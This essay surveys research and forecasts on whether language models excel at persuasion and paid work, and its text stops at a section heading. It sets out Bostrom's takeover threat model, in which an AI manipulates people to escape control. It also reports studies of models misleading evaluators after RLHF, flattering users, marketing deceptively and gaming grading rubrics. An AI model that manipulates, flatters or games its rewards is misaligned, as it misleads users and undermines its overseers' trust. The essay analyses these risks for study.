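# Persuasion and economic productivity as possible special strengths of language models

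## What persuasion, manipulation and economic productivity mean here

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and write text in reply to requests. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People talk with these assistants about politics, money and health, and give them work they might otherwise have paid a person to do. Researchers and forecasters now argue about whether language models are especially good at influencing people and at paid work, and what they should be compared with. A model might sell better than most salespeople and still be far better at mathematics than at selling. It might also win every debate in a laboratory but change few people's minds in everyday life.

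### Bostrom's six abilities

The pairing of these two abilities owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* considered how machines much more intelligent than people might arise and whether anyone could control them. Bostrom thought that AI systems might have very different skill profiles, and picked out six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes them as follows.

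| Ability | What it would give an AI seeking power |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A way to make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | The means to reach distant goals and overcome opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escape from human control, support, and influence over what people decide to do |
| Hacking | Stolen hardware, money and infrastructure, and another way to escape control |
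| Technology research | Military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Money to spend on the takeover |

Social manipulation and economic productivity, unlike the others, both give an AI a way to get people to do things for it. An AI without a body depends on that help, which it can get by persuading people or paying them.

Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so a model that outsold every individual salesperson would still fall short. In a review that the guide quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned the premise behind the list. He argued that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power, since brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without a comparable jump in power.

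The book also came out before modern language models, nearly all of which use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. Bostrom's scenario begins with a "seed AI" that improves itself and acquires whichever of the six abilities it lacked. The scenario is a reason to care whether an AI is good at persuasion and at earning money, but it provides no evidence about whether a system that learned from human writing would be good at either.

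### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. The person can, at least in theory, resist it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes persuasion from coercion, which uses threats and other incentives that a person cannot refuse, and from exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances.

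Persuasion here includes both honest argument and manipulation. Honest or "rational" persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that works by making the person believe something false.

Suppose an electricity supplier uses a chatbot to win customers from a rival. The chatbot could compare the two tariffs using a customer's last twelve bills and show her the saving, which is honest persuasion because she can check the figures. It could deceive her by falsely claiming that the rival is about to go bankrupt. Or it could manipulate her using only true statements, by repeatedly bringing up the winter when her heating failed until she signs up just to be rid of the worry.

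A conversation can mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and describes problems with each. The trickery account, for example, doesn't cover nagging and peer pressure, which seem manipulative but don't require a trick. It is also unclear whether a surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation is manipulating them by mentioning the 90% survival rate but not the 10% fatality rate. Both figures are true, but some evidence suggests that patients choose differently depending on which one they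 hear.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. This definition fits deception well but is a poor fit for open nagging. According to the report, the line between manipulation and legitimate influence is contentious in practice.

Writers on AI also use "persuasion" more narrowly or more broadly than this. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses it only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses it more broadly, to include deception, relationship-building, capturing attention and changing what whole groups take for granted. The talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability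 to Influence Humans* lists persuasion, deception and "relationship-seeking" under separate headings, the last meaning output that encourages users to treat the model as a social partner. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about how persuasive AI is because they define the word differently.

### Economic productivity

Economic productivity, in the sense closest to Bostrom's, is the ability to earn income or do work that others pay for, alone or with people. Economists usually use "productivity" to mean output per hour of work. A firm's output per hour can rise because its staff use a model that could not earn anything by itself.

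A model may translate a technical manual as well as a professional translator does, but this describes only the quality of one piece of work. A translation agency whose staff use the model may still not deliver more manuals each month, because the staff may spend the time they save on checking. A model given an email account and a budget might also be able to run a translation business itself, finding clients, quoting prices, delivering on time and ending the year with more money than it started with. Bostrom's scenario needs something like this last ability, which requires more than good translation.

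Today, the gains from a model's work go to the customers who use it and the company they pay to run it. To spend money on plans of its own, an AI would need control over its earnings as well as the skill to earn them.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do, and how well, under given conditions. A propensity is how often the model actually behaves in a given way. The two can vary separately, so a model may be very good at manipulating people but rarely try to.

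Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, designed an experiment around this difference. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as moving a participant toward one side of a policy question. In one version, the instructions told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the same kind of goal without naming any tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. A control group read information cards and did not talk to a model. The researchers counted how often the model used manipulative tactics under each set of instructions, and separately measured whether people changed their beliefs or behavior. More frequent use of manipulative tactics did not reliably go with more change in beliefs or behavior.

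They call the change in people "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulation, because an honest argument in the same conversation may have caused it. Any experiment that records only people's answers before and after has the same limitation.

Another weakness of capability tests is that their results depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that researchers use to bring out a model's best performance. A poor result may reflect a weak model or a careless prompt. This applies to paid work as much as to persuasion. For example, a model that could finish a spreadsheet will fail without software to open the file.

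### How developers make a language model

Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a passage. A training program compares each prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the correct continuation more likely. The weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) describe the result as a model that predicts patterns in how people use language, drawn from hundreds of billions of words or more. To predict the next line of a sales letter, a quarrel or a tax memo, the model has to learn something about how each usually goes.

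The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant, so developers add post-training. They show the model examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning, in which a score for each reply makes similar replies more or less likely. The score can come from human raters, and developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the raters' judgments and score new replies in bulk. The score can also come from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or running the model's code to see whether it passes its tests.

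During training, a reply can be rewarded because human raters think it is good or because it passes a fixed, automatic test. Such tests are far easier to write for arithmetic than for a marketing plan. People who expect language models to have a natural advantage in persuasion and paid work point to the models' training on human text and human ratings. Doubters point to the automatic tests, which favor mathematics and code, or to obstacles outside the model, such as the need to win people's attention and trust.

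Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps most on problems where someone can verify each step. Developers increasingly run models as agents, which combine a model with software that lets it browse the web, operate a computer, keep notes and work toward a goal over many actions, checking the result of each before choosing the next. For example, a chat model can draft an invoice, while an agent can also send it, check three weeks later whether the client has paid, and write a reminder if not. Tests of an agent measure the model and its tools together, so better tools can raise the score even when the model hasn't changed.

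### "Especially skilled" compared with what

One way to judge a model is to compare it with people, and the result depends on which people. Linch suggests four rough levels: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and meaningfully beyond the best humans in several important ways. A model that beats paid volunteers who have never tried to change a stranger's mind has reached the first level. Speed also affects the comparison, because a model can write several paragraphs while a person is still typing a sentence, and this may account for part of a win. A test of what a model would do in practice should include that advantage, but a test of whether it argues better, line for line, should control for it.

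A model's persuasion or paid work can also be compared with its other skills. Selling and programming have no common unit of measurement, so people usually compare the model with humans at each. If a model outsells 60 salespeople in 100 and outperforms 95 programmers in 100, selling is the weaker skill, even though the model beats the typical salesperson. This method is imperfect because passing most people takes only a small improvement when their abilities are close together, but a much larger one when they differ widely.

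A system's effect in the world can also differ from its test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in use. Simon thinks being persuasive is easy and getting someone's attention is hard. Researchers avoid the hard part by paying participants to take part in the conversation. In paid work, the equivalent hurdles are a client's trust, background knowledge missing from the written instructions, and the firm's willingness to change how it operates. Scale, however, can make the total effect large even when each conversation does little. If only one conversation in 200 changes a vote, a million conversations still change 5,000. So Linch can consistently hold that current systems out-persuade professionals in the laboratory but probably not in the world.

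### Reading the measurements

Studies of persuasion often report a percentage-point shift. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, let some of them talk with a model, and compare their average answer afterward with that of a control group. For example, if the control group averages 50 on whether a city should close its center to cars, and the people who talked with the model average 58, the shift is 8 points. Everyone may have moved a little, or one person in ten may have moved 80 points while the rest stayed put, so the shift doesn't show how many people changed sides. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

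The size of the measured effect depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that already leaned toward one side, which should produce a smaller shift than a comparison with people who read nothing. Results in percentage points can also measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a rise in people's error rate on a task in the same table as changes in agreement.

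Researchers can compare studies that use different scales by expressing each effect in standard deviations (SD). They divide the shift in opinion by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers normally spread around their average. If opinions on the car ban have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 8-point shift is 8 ÷ 25, or 0.32 SD. Another team might use a scale from 1 to 7, find a shift of half a point, and divide by a standard deviation of 1.6 to get 0.31 SD, nearly the same effect. If answers follow the usual bell shape, a shift of 0.32 SD moves the average person from the middle to about 63rd place in a line of 100 people ordered by their original answers. The same 8 points would be 0.8 SD if people's opinions were more alike, with a standard deviation of only 10.

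A common measure of performance on paid work is the win rate, the share of tasks on which graders prefer the model's work to a professional's. Suppose graders compare 200 pairs of reports without knowing who wrote which. They prefer the model's report 80 times and the professional's 90 times, and rate 30 pairs as equal. The win rate is 40%, while wins and ties together make up 55%, and a headline could use either figure. The win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one, though the difference would matter to a client.

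An automation rate is the share of whole projects on which a model's work is at least as good as the professional's. If a model attempts 50 freelance projects, from the client's brief to the finished files, and reviewers judge 4 of the results at least as good as what the freelancer delivered, the automation rate is 8%. The rate doesn't predict how many freelancers will lose their jobs, since these projects may not resemble the rest of their work. A model can have a low automation rate despite a high win rate on single tasks, because there are more steps to get wrong in a long project. If it gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a ten-step project without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

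## The case that language models have a natural advantage in both

Forecasts that AI would become unusually persuasive came before most of the experiments that measure how persuasive it is. In *Persuasion Tools* (November 2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a machine would not need general intelligence to be good at persuasion. He thought that progress in language models would especially help chatbots and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly, defenses to improve too, and society's reasoning to get somewhat worse, but not massively.

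In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) estimated the chance that various kinds of persuasive AI would become feasible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes gave a 15% chance to the most demanding kind, an AI with an even chance of getting someone to trust it above other sources for the next few days, even though they knew it might be lying. An AI companion with the influence of a charismatic partner got 30%, as did an assistant that people rely on for advice and allow to filter their news. Barnes called these figures "very made-up".

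Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast in a social media post on October 25, 2023. He predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. He gave no reason in the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. Two years later, he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to the summary of his Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

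None of these forecasts was about paid work. In a 2023 essay on the future of language models, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who researches the long-term effects of AI, made much of the case that these models have a natural advantage. That case rests on five arguments, some of which apply better to persuasion and others to work.

### Training text records talk and office work

Cotton-Barratt starts from the idea that language models emulate humanity's collective written output rather than the mind of any one person. A model can draw on what thousands of people have already written to angry customers, so it does not have to discover how to calm one. Predicting how a letter continues requires some idea of who is writing, what they want and how they expect the reader to react, so a good predictor of text should pick up a fair amount of psychology. Barnes suspected that persuading most people mainly takes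 standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a show of empathy and shared identity. A model can imitate these more easily than it can construct a long and consistent argument.

Cotton-Barratt asks readers to imagine hiring a crowd of experts who are fast and nearly free but slightly drunk, and who never come into the office. They would be most useful for expert advice, such as teaching, coaching, medicine and law, because many people who can't afford a professional would accept occasional mistakes. They would also take on management early, though it demands more reliability and has to fit into existing organizations. Research and executive work would be harder because less of it follows a script.

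If this argument is right, models should do best at the kinds of selling, advising and administration that people have written about at length, and worse at those that people learn by watching a colleague. But the text usually includes the attempt and not the result. A model trained on ten thousand fundraising letters, with no information about which ones raised money, will learn what such letters usually sound like. The training text also contains textbooks, proofs and computer code, so the argument explains why a model would be good at persuasion and office work, but not why it would be better at them than at mathematics.

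*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model's persuasiveness depends on which texts it imitates. In the experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny. Some of the texts came from a small model trained on conspiracy websites, and others came from the same model after it had also learned to imitate persuasive arguments. The extra training increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Texts by GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model, changed readers' attitudes no more than neutral texts did. General training on human writing evidently did not make every model persuasive, at least when people read a single text and could not reply.

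### Human ratings reward replies that people like and believe

A rater can only reward what looks good to them. A busy rater may score a wrong answer with a confident, tidy explanation above a correct answer that is hard to follow. Training on such scores will make the model's replies more confident and tidy, whether or not they are right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long passages using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on human ratings. Their reward model came from a public website where users vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, they approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before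 and after training, they accepted 70.2% of its answers after training, up from 46.7%. The trained model defended wrong answers by picking out favorable evidence or making it up. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors, but the result is still persuasion, since more people came to believe something false.

Those evaluators had no personal stake in the answers. When people already have an opinion, the easiest way to earn a high rating may be to agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers. They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. People who talked with the flattering model rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted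 it more. They also became more certain that they had been in the right, and less willing to make amends. The flattery influenced people by pushing them further in the direction they already leaned, whereas selling often requires changing the mind of a customer who is reluctant to buy.

People can like a model less without being less persuaded by it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four styles, ranging from accuracy-first to extremely agreeable. Two hundred people discussed three policy questions with it, including whether a four-day week should become standard. Participants found the accuracy-first style less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but there was no significant difference in how often they changed their opinions. With only about 50 people per style, the study could have missed a modest difference.

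Training on ratings therefore does more to make a model's own answers believable than to help it change someone's firmly held view. Approval matters more in paid work, because a satisfied client pays. Training on ratings should thus raise a model's win rate against professionals, including on some tasks where graders miss errors in its work.

### Breadth, speed, patience and numbers

A human expert usually knows one or two subjects well. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues observe in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) that a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. This breadth helps in conversation because nobody knows what the other person will bring up. Someone deciding whether to buy a heat pump may ask about noise, then subsidies, then a cousin's bad experience with the installers. The model can respond to each immediately, and it doesn't lose patience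 after many questions.

Language models also produce text cheaply. Cotton-Barratt calculated that in mid-2023 GPT-4 produced an hour's worth of typing for about $0.60, roughly 5% of the minimum wage in rich countries. Barnes thought that the main limit on persuasion was the supply of personal attention. Friends and partners probably change people's views far more than advertisements do. No campaign has enough people to befriend every voter, but with enough copies of a model it could correspond patiently with each one. Kokotajlo added that software with data from millions of conversations could refine approaches that no individual has enough practice to perfect.

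Other fields gain less from speed and numbers. A thousand copies of a model cannot make cells divide faster or concrete set sooner.

If this argument is right, a model should lose much of its lead when it has to write as slowly and briefly as a person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) slowed and shortened an AI's messages in a contest with trained debaters, and the AI lost much of its lead. This is little comfort to anyone worried about real campaigns, because no one running a campaign would slow the model down.

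Cheap copies also help with mathematics and programming, perhaps more than with persuasion. A developer can run a thousand attempts at a proof, check them automatically and keep the one that works, but a customer who has hung up on one sales pitch won't listen to the rest. Having many copies also helps little when one minister or one large client makes the decision, since that person may prefer to hear from someone they have known for years.

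### Much paid work arrives and leaves as text

Translators, claims handlers and accountants can spend whole days receiving files and sending back others. Unlike plumbing, this work doesn't require a body, so a model can do it. If models' advantage comes from working with text, AI should change offices well before building sites, and it should do best at jobs where the files contain everything the worker needs.

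Written records often leave out the knowledge behind a decision. A manager's two-line email giving a project to Ana instead of Tom may draw on months of watching both of them work, none of which is in the inbox. Cotton-Barratt raised a related doubt about executive work, which might depend on thinking that people don't put into words. He guessed that a model could get around this by reasoning everything out in writing, which might be fast enough to be useful even if it took a hundred times as long.

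Proofs and programs are also text, so this argument doesn't set office work apart from a model's other skills either. Cotton-Barratt expected software engineering to advance relatively early partly because it is easy to tell whether a program works, an advantage that most office work lacks.

### Developers train for what customers buy

Developers earn money when people find their models useful. They learn which tasks to improve from customers' requests and complaints, and use the revenue to pay for expert-written examples and further training. If this argument is right, performance should rise fastest where the market is largest, and should improve noticeably after a developer sets out to serve a particular profession.

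People spend a lot of money on persuasion. Barnes put the digital advertising industry at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and spending on propaganda at tens of billions. Four years later, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) cited a projection of $513 billion for online advertising in 2025.

However, demand alone does not give developers a way to meet it, and companies pay for programming too. The commercial incentives for persuasion also differ. An advertiser wants to change what people do, while a company that runs a chat assistant wants its users to keep coming back. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to curb flattery, because it keeps people engaged. Commercial pressure could therefore make assistants very good at keeping customers without making them better at changing the minds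 of people who disagree.

### How far imitation can go

Cotton-Barratt's essay also gives a reason to doubt that training on human text would take models far beyond people. In most fields the human level isn't special, so a machine that is improving quickly should pass it without slowing down. But a model that learns by imitating people is trained to match human performance, so he expected progress from imitation alone to level off near the best human work. One reader objected that predicting human text perfectly would itself take superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt replied that he expected progress to slow near the human level, but did not claim that such models could never do anything superhuman.

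An imitator can outperform everyone it imitates. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained only on records of human chess games that sometimes played better than any player in those records. It did this by choosing the move to which it assigned the highest probability. Individual players blunder in different ways, so their blunders tend to cancel out while their good moves coincide.

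Abreu and colleagues reproduced this with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts, and trained a model on the experts' writing. The model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. They also describe two other ways a model can outperform the experts it imitates. It can combine facts that no single expert knew all of, or it can follow whichever expert knows the subject best, even though the training text does not identify that expert.

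Following the right expert works only if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts, A and B, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if the average of this product, taken over the test questions, is above zero:

(A's score − B's score) × (A's share of the text − B's share of the text)

Suppose an accountant scores 0.9 on tax questions and a salesperson scores 0.4, and the accountant wrote 80% of the text about tax and the salesperson wrote the other 20%. The difference in scores is 0.5 and the difference in shares of the text is 0.6, so the product is 0.3. If the salesperson had written 80% instead, the product would be −0.3, and the model would mostly learn the salesperson's mistakes.

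All this helps with advice and desk work more than with persuasion. A tax question has a correct answer that good accountants agree on, but there is no single correct sales pitch, and customers may have learned to ignore the most common opening line.

### Training on results

A developer can go beyond imitation by training a model on outcomes, using reinforcement learning with people's actual responses to each message as the score. This doesn't require a person to have written anything as good before. Cotton-Barratt expected this to work quickly for writing arguments that persuade a particular audience, if there was plenty of data on that audience's reactions. Barnes estimated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 5 million hours of people's time, or 30 million ten-minute conversations, each ending with a report of what the person now thinks.

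Meta has tried a version of this on Facebook, with a model that suggests new wordings for advertisers' text. Jiang and colleagues started with a model trained to imitate good examples. Using click records from past advertisements that differed only in wording, they trained a reward model to predict which wording would do better. They then trained the ad-writing model to produce text that the reward model scored highly, with penalties for length and for drifting too far from its original style. For ten weeks in 2024, they randomly gave about 35,000 advertisers either this model or the original one. Advertisers with the click-trained model got 6.7% more clicks per view, so an advertisement that would have drawn 300 clicks from 10,000 views would draw about 320.

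This is good evidence that training on outcomes can beat imitation with real audiences. It is weaker evidence of superhuman persuasion, because the model was compared with another model, not with the best copywriters, and advertisers chose which suggestions to use. Clicks also don't always lead to purchases, but Meta trained on clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning made a small model more persuasive to simulated listeners, including some it had not trained with, though it remained less persuasive than the leading models. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose 14.0%, so part of the gain may have come from dishonesty. Dalmiere and colleagues added a final stage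 of training on pairs of arguments, one of which had changed people's minds more than the other. This increased the model's effect on readers by only 0.03 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, the model learned from a fixed set of old arguments and could not try new ones and see how people responded.

This advantage depends on which outcome the developer measures. Barnes pointed out that what people say they believe right after a conversation may differ from what they really believe, and from how they act a month later. Follow-up surveys can help, but they are slower and yield less data. The problem is worse for more ambitious paid work. Cotton-Barratt doubted that developers would soon have enough data to train a model to be superhuman at building a profitable company. A year of running a business produces one profit figure, which depends partly on luck, and the developer would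 still have to work out which of several thousand decisions to reward.

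## The case that these are not special strengths

Some doubters expect language models to become strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. On this feedback view, persuasion and open-ended work will lag because a developer who can't tell which of a model's decisions worked has little to train it on. Other doubters accept that models argue well and write good reports. On their bottleneck view, people's attention and trust, and the way firms operate, limit what those skills achieve.

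The feedback view is about how persuasion and paid work compare with a model's other skills, while the bottleneck view is about how test results compare with effects in the world. Someone can hold both views and still believe that models out-argue most people.

### Practice needs a score

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the feedback view into a rule he called "verifier's law". In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), he argued that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He listed five properties that make a task well suited to training: people agree on what a good answer is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the check rarely mistakes a bad answer for a good one, and it can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. Wei expected AI to solve any solvable problem with these properties within a few years.

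He also expected a "jagged edge", with models superb at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of a 2026 talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives the example of models that excel at code and mathematics but have stumbled on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, where the right answer is to drive because the car has to be there.

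Suppose a developer wants a model to write a short program that picks out overdue invoices. The model writes 64 versions. A testing program runs each version on the same invoices, for which the developer already knows the answers, and scores it 1 if it gets them all right and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to read the code. A common training method then compares each score with the group's average. If 16 versions pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing version is 0.75 above average and each failing version is 0.25 below. Training makes the passing versions more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these differences, and then the model tries again.

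Now suppose the developer wants the model to persuade a commuter to cycle to work. The model can't try 64 times with the same commuter, because after one conversation she has heard the arguments. The developer has to recruit 64 commuters instead. Some will already own a bicycle and others will live 20 miles from the office, so a high score may reflect the commuter rather than the argument. Each conversation takes ten minutes. Afterward the commuters report how likely they are to cycle, and some will exaggerate to be polite. Checking in March whether they are still cycling would be a better measure, but that means waiting months, some commuters may have moved away, and others could be cycling because their car broke down.

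This noise is expensive. Imagine that one line of argument really does move people 2 points further than another on a 100-point scale, while individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need this many conversations for each line of argument:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 2)² ≈ 1,570

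The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard constants for those two thresholds. At $20 an hour, the rate Barnes used in *Risks from AI persuasion*, the comparison would cost about $10,500. Training doesn't need to settle every such comparison, because errors average out over many rounds, but the developer still has to pay for enough conversations to average over, while testing a short program costs almost nothing.

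Reinforcement learning needs many attempts even when checking the answers takes no effort. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the first release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens, or fragments of words, on each problem from a US mathematics contest, and a later release used about 23,000. If training gives only a pass or a fail at the end, the model gets at most one bit of information from each attempt, whereas in pre-training it gets a correction at every token.

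Much paid work is hard to judge when it is delivered. A clause that a lawyer writes into a contract is really tested only if the two sides have a dispute, which may never happen. The client can rate the contract on the day it arrives, but that rating mostly reflects whether the contract looks thorough.

### Opinion shifts and ratings as rewards

Proponents of the advantage view reply that a reward doesn't have to be perfect. A developer can train on changes in survey answers or on clients' ratings, much as Meta trained on clicks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that post-training and prompting increased persuasiveness more than using larger models or personalizing arguments did. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that training can't improve persuasion.

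For open-ended work, developers can replace the single correct answer with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. If a model drafts a reply to a customer whose parcel has gone missing, the rubric might give 3 points for the correct refund, 2 for the date by which the refund will arrive and 1 for an apology. A second model marks the reply. A reply with the correct refund and an apology but no date earns 4 points out of 6, a reward of 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the ordinary reward for mathematics and code as a rubric with only one item. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, accepts that automatic checks of correctness fail for the vast majority of real-world tasks, but also describes an experiment in which training on both rubrics and correctness checks worked better than training on either alone.

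A model can also learn to satisfy the rubric without doing the job. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that scoring each item separately leaves training open to this gaming, and proposes comparing pairs of answers instead. The model writing to the parcel customer could earn its 2 points by promising a refund on Friday, though nobody at the firm has agreed to that date. Comparing two letters may not expose this either if the grader can't see the firm's accounts.

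So developers can train models for persuasion and office work, but mostly by using substitutes for the real goal. If the feedback view is right, models should improve fastest at what the substitutes measure, such as a change of opinion after ten minutes, and more slowly at earning trust over several years.

### Getting someone to listen

Simon thinks that changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention. Text is now very cheap to produce, but reaching readers isn't. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would pay between $48 and $75 per voter persuaded by a chatbot, against $100 with traditional methods. That is a useful saving of about a quarter to a half, but it's far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing.

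In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of it in the US midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters texted, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. A better argument later in the conversation cannot persuade the 9,830 who never replied. An hour is a long time to spend with a campaign's chatbot, though, and the figures would be more informative if compared with the response to texts from human volunteers.

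Tadepalli calls the laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants give the AI their attention, read long paragraphs packed with facts, and trust the AI by default. A doorstep canvasser first has to get people to listen. Tadepalli also suspects that people who sign up for such studies don't hold their views very strongly. This suspicion is less convincing, since in one experiment Linch cites, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

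An AI can also be more persuasive because of how people treat it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself either as an AI or as a person. People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. Arguing back makes people think of more reasons for their own position, so those who didn't were easier to persuade. The advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, and it disappeared when participants received a one-way message. Most advertisements and social media posts are one-way messages.

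Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of it, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Too much else happens in an election for this to show whether the advertisements worked, and making an advertisement with AI is very different from having an AI talk with a voter. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report is from 2024, when models were weaker, and OpenAI can only report the operations it catches.

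### Persuasion as a test case

Tadepalli is interested in persuasion partly because it might reveal something about other skills. AI has made rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers, and it matters a great deal whether this carries over to "fuzzy" tasks, such as deciding which research project is worth pursuing. That's difficult to determine because fuzzy tasks are hard to score. Persuasion is unusual because researchers can compare test results with elections and other real events. Tadepalli concludes that models have mastered the part of persuasion that experiments measure but not the fuzzier parts, such as getting a stranger to listen.

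But a disappointing election has at least three possible explanations. The models may lack the fuzzier skills, as Tadepalli thinks. They may have those skills, but voters may ignore every text message. Or the campaigns may have used the models badly. Only the first explanation would suggest that models will struggle with fuzzy tasks in general. To test these explanations, a campaign could randomly assign voters to receive texts from skilled volunteers or a well-designed chatbot, then count both replies and votes. If the volunteers got far more replies, that would suggest the models lack a skill. If neither got many, it would be more likely that voters ignore texts.

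Linch, who writes for the research organization Forethought, comes to a similar conclusion by placing current models on a scale of human persuasive ability. The scale includes a professional level, such as salespeople making sales or diplomats negotiating, and a peak human level, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. In October 2026, Linch put AI persuasion, broadly defined, between the median human and the median professional, with only moderate confidence. The experiments suggested a higher level, but Linch gave more weight to how little AI persuasion had visibly changed the world.

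Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, rates mid-2026 models between professionals and the best humans in laboratory settings, but still between median humans and professionals in the real world. The real-world rating covers long relationships and building movements, which a single text conversation doesn't test. Linch adds that industries built on persuasion seem to be adopting language models at about the normal rate for office jobs. If models were already as good as professionals at many parts of selling, Linch would expect adoption closer to the very high rate among software engineers.

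Slow adoption is ambiguous evidence, however. A sales director may keep chatbots away from important clients because the chatbots sell badly, or because a chatbot that invents a discount could lose the firm a contract. The client would hear that mistake before anyone could correct it, whereas a programmer can test code before anyone else sees it.

### From a good document to a finished job

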